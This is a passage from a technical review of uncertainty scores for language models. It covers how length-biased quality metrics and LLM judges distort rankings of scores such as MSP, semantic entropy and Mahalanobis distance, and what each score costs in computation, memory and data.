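On bAbI, the two density scores swap places. With Vicuna, MD is positive under both metrics (0.36 and 0.57), so BERTScore doesn't always reverse its sign. The BERTScore results for LLaMA-2 also include extreme values. P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true, changes from −0.13 to 0.98, and a score based on pointwise mutual information changes from −0.35 to −1.93.

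Such values can arise when almost all answers have the same grade and one has a much lower grade. If a score rejects that answer after a fraction $f$ of the set, the PRR over the whole curve is approximately

$$\mathrm{PRR}\approx1+\ln(1-f)$$

By this formula, P(True) would have rejected the bad answer after 2% of the set, MD after 73% and the mutual-information score after 95%. MD's change of sign could therefore come from the position of a single answer among 200. This possibility is a reason not to read much into the reversal.

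Conditional PMI starts from the average negative log-probability per token. At steps where the model is uncertain, it lowers the score if the chosen token would have been unlikely without the article. Summaries with words specific to the article therefore count as more certain, and the same words raise ROUGE-L when they also appear in the reference. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that the conflict between ROUGE-L and AlignScore reflects the limits of ROUGE-L for judging summaries. With Mistral the two metrics nearly agree, and conditional PMI gets 0.32 by ROUGE-L and 0.28 by AlignScore.

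The reversal is more systematic in translation. For both models and both language pairs, MSP does better than the degree matrix score under COMET but worse under AlignScore. The degree matrix score in the table uses an entailment model to compare sampled translations, and AlignScore's training data include entailment examples. When the same score uses word overlap instead, its PRR on German–English with Stable LM rises from 0.41 to 0.46 under COMET but falls from 0.31 to 0.10 under AlignScore.

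The advantage under AlignScore therefore comes from the entailment model. Entailment may detect errors of meaning that word overlap misses, or the entailment model and AlignScore may make similar mistakes. Human grades for the same translations could show which explanation is right.

### Why a ranking of bad summaries means little

The XSum summaries scored so low (an average AlignScore of 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral) that the PRR depends on where the few good ones fall in the uncertainty ranking.

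Suppose a model writes 100 summaries, of which three get a grade of 1 and the others get 0. If a score keeps all three good summaries to the end, its PRR up to 50% rejection is 1.00. If it rejects one of them first and keeps the other two to the end, its PRR drops to −0.17, which is worse than random rejection.

In a test set of 2,000 summaries with the same average, about 60 would get a grade of 1, so a single summary would matter less. But grading errors would still matter a lot. If AlignScore wrongly gave full marks to 1% of the bad summaries, about a third of those 60 would be bad.

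PRR also doesn't show how small the possible gain is. In the example, rejecting the worst half of the summaries raises the average grade only from 0.03 to 0.06, and both sets are too poor to show users. The sampling-based scores' lead on XSum and the −0.59 for robust density estimation (RDE) with Stable LM are therefore weak evidence of how these scores would rank summaries from a competent model.

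### Results by output length

Vashurin and colleagues also pooled both models' outputs across all datasets and split them by length in characters into seven groups of similar size. The table shows the PRR for each group, with AlignScore as the quality metric.

| Characters | MSP | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix | MD | RMD | RDE | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.12 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
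| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | −0.48 | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.23 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.18 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

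MSP loses most of its value as outputs get longer. The degree matrix score rises to 0.78, then falls back to about where it began. Semantic entropy has no steady trend, and its two lowest values are 0.45 for outputs of 3 to 6 characters and 0.44 for the longest outputs. The three density scores never exceed 0.16. Vashurin and colleagues recommend likelihood scores for short answers, where they match sampling with less computation, and sampling-based scores for longer outputs.

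However, length is confounded with task. Reference answers are shortest on MMLU, CoQA and TriviaQA, longer for summaries and translations, and longest on GSM8K. The groups from 86 to 210 characters should therefore be mostly summaries and translations. The average AlignScore is below 0.1 for summaries and above 0.8 for translations.

This explains why the degree matrix score reaches 0.77 and 0.78 in these two groups, although it never exceeds 0.31 on XSum or on either translation dataset when AlignScore is the quality metric. Most of its success in the pooled groups must come from separating summaries from translations. Sampled summaries probably differ from each other more than sampled translations do, so the score can separate the two tasks without ranking the outputs of either one well.

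The density scores can't benefit in the same way if each dataset has its own reference set, because a typical summary and a typical translation then get similar distances. HUQ-MD's results support this explanation. On the two translation datasets, its PRR by AlignScore is within 0.03 of perplexity's, but in the pooled group from 86 to 138 characters, its PRR is −0.03 and perplexity's is 0.41. HUQ-MD ranks each output against training examples, and if those come from the output's own dataset, the ranking removes the differences between datasets.

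The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length. A cleaner test would compare short and long outputs within one dataset.

### How a shared length bias inflates a score

A more serious problem arises when an uncertainty score and a quality metric both depend on length. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show that any bias the two share can make the score look better than it is.

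ROUGE-L's usual form, which combines precision and recall, favours short answers. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets 1.00, but "The capital of France is Paris" gets only 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. With a threshold of 0.5, the second answer counts as wrong. MSP also favours short answers.

Suppose a model gives eight answers and assigns every token a probability of 0.9. The short answers have two tokens and the long ones have ten, and half of each group is right. The quality metric grades the short answers correctly but marks every long one wrong. For comparison, an ideal score is 0 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones.

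| Answers | Truth | Grade | MSP | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short | Right | Right | 0.19 | 0 |
| Two short | Wrong | Wrong | 0.19 | 1 |
| Two long | Right | Wrong | 0.65 | 0 |
| Two long | Wrong | Wrong | 0.65 | 1 |

In this example, MSP contains no information about correctness, so its AUROC is 0.50 when measured against the truth, while the ideal score's is 1.00. Both have an AUROC of 0.83 when measured against the biased grades, which makes an uninformative score look as good as a perfect one.

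Random grading errors do less damage. Let $a$ be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, the proof in the appendix of Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUROC}}=\tfrac12+(a+b-1)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}-\tfrac12\right)$$

With $a=b=0.9$, AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, the chance level, but their order stays the same as long as $a+b$ is greater than 1. In a finite test set, random errors can still favour one score by chance.

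### How large is the bias in practice?

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven quality metrics. They used four models of about seven billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) and the question sets TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The prompt asked for a single brief but complete sentence. People graded 450 of Qwen2.5's answers, with four annotations each.

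The table compares the metrics after applying the threshold shown. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. The other columns are rank correlations with the metric's grades. For the two likelihood scores, higher means more certain, so a positive correlation means that answers graded right look more certain.

| Metric and threshold | Kappa with people | Answer length | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
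|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L, 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| BERTScore, 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| ROUGE-L recall, 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| AlignScore, 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Language-model judge | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The annotators agree with each other at 0.83 to 0.86, and AlignScore and the judge agree with them about as well. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, a common choice in earlier work, shows no agreement with them. Santilli and colleagues attribute such failures to poor thresholds, which can give nearly all answers the same label. ROUGE-L recall avoids the length bias because extra words don't lower the score, but a model could get full marks by listing the right answer among several wrong ones.

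Sequence probability, which has a correlation of −0.9 with answer length, looks excellent under ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 but poor under the judge. Perplexity does slightly better than sequence probability under the judge and much worse under most of the length-biased metrics. Even the number of tokens in an answer does well as an uncertainty score under the overlap and embedding metrics, but comes last under AlignScore and the judge.

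A trained score can learn the bias in the grades used to train it. Santilli and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hidden states with two sets of grades. When trained on ROUGE-L grades, its scores had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length and only 0.1 with the judge's grades. When trained on the judge's grades, its scores had no correlation with length and a correlation of 0.4 with the judge's grades, the highest of any score tested. The trained density scores from 2025 could inherit biases in the same way, although AlignScore, which supplied most of their grades, depends little on length.

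These results affect how to interpret the 2023 LM-Polygraph study, in which MSP had the highest average PRR with ROUGE-L as the quality metric. An earlier workshop paper by Santilli et al., *On a Spurious Interaction between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, attributes conflicting conclusions in the literature to this interaction between length-sensitive scores and overlap metrics. On CoQA, MSP led perplexity in the 2023 study by 0.24 with Vicuna and 0.12 with LLaMA-2 when answers were graded with ROUGE-L. In the later benchmark, which used AlignScore for CoQA, the lead was 0.04 with both Mistral and Stable LM. The models and prompts also changed, so the metric may explain only part of the difference. But MSP was still among the best scores for question answering, so its success on short answers doesn't depend on ROUGE-L.

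### Language models as judges

Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges, after checking them against human grades for each new task. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (ICLR 2026), Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues examined how reliable such judges are. They tested 14 scores on CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD with models from the Llama 3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 families.

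One experiment measured how much better a researcher could make a method look by choosing the metric. For each score, the table gives the share of tests in which it ranked in the top three, first with the average of several judges as the metric and then with the most favourable metric available.

| Score | Average of judges | Most favourable metric |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (greedy decoding) | 0.375 | 0.688 |
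| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| SAR | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |

Perplexity's share could more than triple. A paper that proposes a new score and reports only one metric may therefore overstate the score's success, even if the metric was not deliberately chosen to favor it.

Answer length ranks among the top three in 31% of the tests even with several judges, but it came last with a judge in Santilli and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that their study asked for one-sentence answers, which limits how much length can vary. When answers can be any length, a model that can't answer correctly may write more, so length can be evidence of an error. A score's dependence on length is a problem only if the metric's errors also depend on length.

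The two studies also differ on length normalisation. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that it does harm in almost every setting except detecting inputs with shuffled words. Their result for MSP and perplexity fits this conclusion, but the one for semantic entropy on questions does not, because the normalised version ranks among the top three far more often than the unnormalised one.

Grades from a single judge are also noisy. They can change when the same judge is run again, and they differ across prompts and models. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that the choice of one judge gives the AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or a 95% interval of about ±0.08, which is as large as many published differences between scores. They propose computing the AUROC separately for each of several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges halves the standard deviation, and using more than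 about ten reduces it little further.

Averaging can't remove an error that all judges share. On COLLIE, a dataset that asks for text meeting exact constraints, a program can check each output. Two texts may meet the same constraints but have nothing else in common, so judges that compared the output with a reference often ranked the uncertainty scores differently from the exact check. Only the largest judges with an adapted prompt agreed with the exact check to some extent. Santilli and colleagues add that results may be too favourable if the same model is both the judge and part of the uncertainty score.

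The studies don't fully agree about AlignScore either. It matched people's grades closely in Santilli and colleagues' test, but in Ielanskyi and colleagues' experiments it ranked uncertainty scores differently from all other metrics. Ielanskyi and colleagues used AlignScore's default settings and suspect that adjusting them would help. A metric that agrees with people on most answers can also still rank the uncertainty scores differently than people's grades would, because its few errors may favour particular scores.

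The evidence for judges is better for individual claims. Vashurin and colleagues had people check a sample of GPT-4's decisions on whether claims in generated biographies were true. GPT-4 agreed with the human checkers on 98% of 97 English claims and 89% of the claims in Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

### Which verdicts on density scores survive?

Density scores' success at separating datasets doesn't depend on a quality metric, because the source of each text is known. The evidence on answer quality needs more care, because neither Santilli and colleagues nor Ielanskyi and colleagues tested MD, RMD or RDE.

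In the two LM-Polygraph benchmarks, density scores fail within a task whichever quality metric is used. In the 2023 study, their averages over the six datasets are also near zero with BERTScore, between −0.07 and 0.11, while MSP averages 0.30 and 0.50. In the larger benchmark, no density score exceeds 0.11 on summaries or translations with either model or any metric.

A length bias in the quality metric might have hidden some of MD's value. The average of a few hidden states varies more than the average of many, so short answers tend to lie farther from the reference mean. Suppose the tokens' hidden states are independent with variance 1, and half of the answers have two tokens and half have ten. Their averages have variances of 0.5 and 0.1, and the variance of the whole set is 0.3. The expected MD per coordinate is then 1.67 for short answers and 0.33 for long ones. A metric that gives short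 answers higher scores would make MD look worse, because MD rates those answers as more uncertain. But MD also fails on TriviaQA by AlignScore and on MMLU by accuracy, so length bias in the metric can't be the main cause of its poor results.

How far density scores trail likelihood scores depends on the quality metric. For French–English translation with Stable LM, MSP scores 0.34 and MD 0.00 under COMET, but both score 0.09 under AlignScore. The gap closes mostly because MSP's score falls, so MD is still not useful here. The degree matrix score beats MD under both metrics.

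The exception for school mathematics is graded more reliably than most results, because accuracy on GSM8K compares only the final number with the reference. Longer solutions may still be wrong more often, so a density score that partly measures length could provide real evidence of errors. The exception does not appear in the longest group of the length table, where the density scores lie between −0.14 and 0.09. That group is graded with AlignScore and probably mixes solutions with long translations and summaries, so it doesn't refute the GSM8K result.

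Two other results that favour density scores are less secure. In Ren and colleagues' abstention test on mixed news, stories and dialogues, output RMD beats perplexity on human ratings but not on ROUGE-1, though the human ratings deserve more weight. MD's first place on Wang and colleagues' questions about invented entities disappeared when people judged the answers instead of a language model.

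## What does each score cost in computation, data and access?

Likelihood scores need almost no computation beyond generating the answer. Sampling-based scores multiply the computation for every query, but several of them work with any model that returns text. Density scores add only a few percent to the computation per query, but they need hidden states, reference data and, in their trained form, graded answers. If grading is free, a trained density score can save enough computation over semantic entropy to offset the computation used to fit it within about 600 queries. It never saves computation over maximum sequence probability (MSP), because MSP uses less per query.

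### What a user must supply

| Score | Extra generations | Helper model | Access to the model | Data for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, perplexity | None | None | Token probabilities | None |
| Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | None | Entailment | Probabilities of alternative tokens | None |
| Lexical similarity | Several | None | Text | None |
| Degree matrix (entailment) | Several | Entailment | Text | None |
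| Semantic entropy | Several | Entailment | Token probabilities, or text for the discrete variant | None |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) | Several | Text similarity | Token probabilities | None |
| MD, RDE | None | None | Hidden states | Reference texts |
| RMD | None | None | Hidden states | Reference and background texts |
| SAPLMA | None | None | Hidden states | Graded answers |
| SATRMD+MSP | None | None | Hidden states of all layers, token probabilities | Graded answers and background prompts |

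Vashurin and colleagues rate the computation required as low for the density scores and most likelihood scores, and high for every score that compares samples. CCP's low rating holds only relative to sampling. If CCP checks ten alternatives per token, a 30-token answer requires 300 entailment comparisons, while semantic entropy with five samples requires at most 20.

Scores that can be computed without labels still require some labeled outputs if users are to see a meaningful confidence value. A system can withhold the most uncertain tenth of its outputs using only a record of past scores. But to show users what quality to expect, it needs quality grades for earlier outputs with similar scores. Vashurin and colleagues fit a monotonic curve to pairs of scores and quality grades, which converts any score into an expected quality without changing the ranking of outputs.

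### Running times on Llama 3.1 8B

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* reports running times averaged over all its test inputs, using five samples for each sampling-based score.

| Score | Seconds | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (plain generation) | 2.10 | – |
| SAPLMA | 2.10 | 0.04% |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 2.21 | 5.3% |
| SATRMD+MSP | 2.26 | 7.6% |
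| Lexical similarity | 8.69 | 315% |
| Semantic entropy | 9.47 | 350% |
| Degree matrix | 9.47 | 350% |
| SAR | 16.89 | 700% |

The paper's table gives these times per batch, but its text describes them as times per instance. Both are correct if each batch held one input, but the paper doesn't give the batch size. With batches of ten, plain generation would take 0.21 seconds per answer instead of 2.10, but the percentages would stay the same.

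Generating five samples takes about 6.6 seconds, judging by the time for lexical similarity, which needs no helper model. Semantic entropy and the degree matrix score each take only 0.8 seconds longer, for the entailment step. SAR takes 8.2 seconds longer than lexical similarity, probably because it weighs each token by how much the meaning changes when that token is deleted.

The overhead of sampling also depends on the task. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, approximate the cost of semantic entropy with $S$ samples as

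$$S\,(T_{\text{pre}}+T_{\text{gen}})\,C_{\text{LLM}}+O(S^2)$$

where $T_{\text{pre}}$ and $T_{\text{gen}}$ are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and the answer, $C_{\text{LLM}}$ is the model's cost per token, and the last term stands for the entailment comparisons. This formula counts the prompt once per sample, but software can process the prompt once and reuse the result. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, an XSum article averages 544 tokens and its summary 30, so five extra summaries would then add only 26% to the number of tokens processed. For GSM8K, with 64-token questions and 129-token solutions, five extra solutions would add about 330%. The difference in time is smaller, because a model reads the tokens of a prompt together but writes an answer one token at a time.

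A similar count explains why the density scores add little overhead. One Mahalanobis distance (MD) in 4,096 dimensions takes about $4{,}096^2\approx17$ million multiplications, so 32 layers take about 540 million per token. Llama 3.1 8B needs roughly 8 billion multiplications to generate a token, so MD adds about 7% and its relative version about 13%. The measured overhead is lower, presumably because a graphics processor can compute the distances for all tokens of an answer at once.

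### Fitting, grading and memory

The running times leave out the work done before the first query. To fit a trained density score, a user must generate $N$ answers and grade them. If each answer takes $t_{\text{gen}}$ seconds to generate and $t_{\text{grade}}$ seconds to grade, the score has repaid this time, relative to semantic entropy, after

$$n=\frac{N\,(t_{\text{gen}}+t_{\text{grade}})}{t_{\text{SE}}-t_{\text{density}}}$$

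queries. Generating 2,000 answers takes 4,200 seconds at the measured speed, and each query with SATRMD+MSP saves 9.47 − 2.26 = 7.21 seconds. If grading costs nothing, the break-even point is therefore about 580 queries, or 290 compared with SAR. These numbers don't depend on whether the times refer to batches or single inputs, because the batch size cancels out.

SATRMD also needs the model's answers to a set of background prompts. If that set has 2,000 prompts too, the break-even point doubles to about 1,170 queries. The user must repeat the fit whenever the model's weights change, since its hidden states change with them.

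Grading takes almost no computation when a program can compare a letter or number with a known answer, but grading long answers can take more computation than any other step. Agnimo and colleagues used about 31 GPU-hours to check long answers from two models with a 70-billion-parameter judge. If they graded 2,000 answers per model, each answer took about 28 GPU-seconds. Adding this grading time to the formula raises the break-even point to about 8,300 queries. This figure is rough because the two studies used different hardware, and long answers would also make sampling slower.

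Memory is another omitted requirement. A covariance matrix for 4,096-dimensional hidden states has 16.8 million entries and takes 67 MB in 32-bit numbers, so the "low" memory rating from Vashurin and colleagues is fair for a score that uses one layer. But a score that uses all 32 layers needs about 2.1 GB, and the relative version needs 4.3 GB because it stores a second set of matrices. The model's own weights take about 16 GB in 16-bit numbers. Semantic entropy needs extra memory for an entailment model. Agnimo and colleagues use DeBERTa-large, which has about 400 million parameters and takes about 1.6 GB in 32-bit numbers.

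Fitting can temporarily require far more memory. The 2,000 GSM8K training solutions contain about 260,000 tokens, and their hidden states at all 32 layers would take up 68 GB in 16-bit numbers. Software can avoid storing them by adding each vector to running sums and computing the mean and covariance from those sums at the end.

### How much reference data is enough?

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 2,000 examples, and up to 5,000 for SciQ and MMLU. On most datasets, 200 to 500 examples were nearly enough. With 500, the break-even point compared with semantic entropy falls to about 150 queries, excluding grading.

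The method may need more data than these results suggest. According to the appendix, the sizes are those used to train the linear regression, so the Gaussians may have been fitted to larger sets. On MMLU, where answers have at most three tokens, 200 questions give at most 600 token vectors, which is too few to determine a covariance in 4,096 dimensions.

Fitting an untrained density score can take little computation. If the reference texts are human-written, the model only has to process each one once, without generating anything. But saving computation is of little use if the score doesn't identify bad answers. In the benchmark by Agnimo and colleagues, MD and RMD were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, and robust density estimation (RDE) was in 7.

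### How many samples are enough?

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues draw five samples, Agnimo and colleagues ten, and Phillips and colleagues 32. Drawing few samples makes the score coarse. Five answers can split into groups in only seven ways (all alike, four alike and one different, and so on), so discrete semantic entropy can take only seven values. Ten answers allow up to 42.

A small sample can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Five samples will all agree 33% of the time, and the estimated entropy will then be zero, just as it would be if the model always gave the same answer. Ten samples will all agree only 11% of the time.

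Small samples underestimate the entropy on average. If ten meanings are equally likely, the true entropy is 2.30, but an estimate from five samples can't exceed 1.61. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that even ten samples gave an underestimate, relative to a reference value from 100 samples. The underestimate is larger for prompts with many possible meanings, so the most uncertain prompts become harder to tell apart.

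Better estimators can partly make up for small samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that adapts the number of samples to each prompt. On average, the method needs 41% fewer generations for the same performance. That would reduce five samples to about three, which would still add far more computation than a trained density score, whose overhead is 5% to 8%.

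### Replacing the samples with a single pass

Training a small model to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state saves even more computation. Semantic entropy probes use the hidden state of the prompt's last token, so they give a score before the language model has written anything. Phillips and colleagues compared such probes with full semantic entropy on seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They used TriviaQA and a set of MMLU questions that can be answered without seeing the options.

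The experiments also included a correctness probe, which is trained on graded answers, and the paper's own method, semantic self-distillation. Semantic self-distillation predicts a mixture of Gaussians over the embeddings of possible answers and uses the mixture's spread as the score. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Score | TriviaQA | MMLU | Work per query | Training data per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
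| Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 | 32 generations and entailment | None |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 | One pass over the prompt | 32 generations and entailment |
| Correctness probe | 0.771 | 0.679 | One pass over the prompt | One graded answer |
| Semantic self-distillation | 0.708 | 0.623 | One pass over the prompt | 32 generations and their embeddings |

The semantic entropy probe does worse than the score it is trained to predict, by 0.045 on TriviaQA and 0.035 on MMLU. Training it takes 128,000 generations, 32 for each of 4,000 prompts, so a user who would otherwise draw five samples per query saves generations only after 25,600 queries. The correctness probe is more accurate on both datasets and needs only 4,000 generations, so the semantic entropy probe is useful mainly when grades are unavailable.

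The comparison includes no Mahalanobis score, so it doesn't show whether a semantic entropy probe or a trained density score is the better substitute for sampling that needs less computation. The closest link to density scores is the correctness probe, which, like SAPLMA, learns to predict correctness from a hidden state. SATRMD+MSP beat SAPLMA in most of the 2025 comparisons, although the plain-MD version did slightly worse than SAPLMA on average in the 2026 retest. Trained density scores might therefore also beat the semantic entropy probe, but this comparison is indirect because SAPLMA uses the answer as well as the prompt.

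Semantic self-distillation provides a different kind of density, because the predicted mixture assigns a likelihood to any answer. Phillips and colleagues used this likelihood to separate a model's own answers from answers to other questions, with AUROCs between 0.895 and 0.989. The AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones were only 0.519 to 0.616. Like the Mahalanobis scores, this density can be used to detect an answer that doesn't belong, but rarely one that is plausible and wrong.

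### When a provider returns only text

Without token probabilities or hidden states, a user can compute lexical similarity, the degree matrix score, eccentricity and discrete semantic entropy, or ask the model for its confidence. When Vashurin and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models using only their text output, the three scores that performed best on average all used entailment to compare sampled answers. On multiple-choice questions, however, asking the model for its confidence worked better and took far less computation.

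Semantic entropy performs about as well when sample probabilities are unavailable and it has to count samples instead of weighting them. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports both versions for Falcon-7B-Instruct, a 2023 model. The AUROC was 0.791 with probabilities and 0.779 without on TriviaQA, 0.831 and 0.828 on BioASQ (biomedical questions), and 0.698 and 0.711 on SVAMP (arithmetic problems). All these differences are smaller than the reported standard deviations. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, gives all samples equal weight when their probabilities are missing.

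The entailment model is also sometimes unnecessary. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* groups answers by their embeddings instead, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) groups multiple-choice answers by their letter.

If the provider also returns token probabilities, MSP costs nothing extra. Agnimo and colleagues recommend it as a baseline, with CCP as an alternative for short answers and for questions about things that don't exist. They found that the rankings from MSP, CCP and a score that combines MSP with ten samples all correlated with each other at 0.78 or higher. Paying for the samples may therefore change few decisions about which answers to withhold.

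Density scores and trained probes require hidden states, so in practice the user needs a model whose weights they can run. With the weights, a user can also score old answers, because one pass over a stored prompt and answer recovers both the token probabilities and the hidden states. Agnimo and colleagues recovered token probabilities this way for answers that people had already annotated.

Scoring a closed model's answers with a different, open model is a poor substitute. Vashurin and colleagues argue that it biases the scores, because the open model would have written something else. This objection matters less for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a prompt's distance from a reference set doesn't depend on which model answers it. A user could compute that distance with any open model and still use a closed one for the answers.
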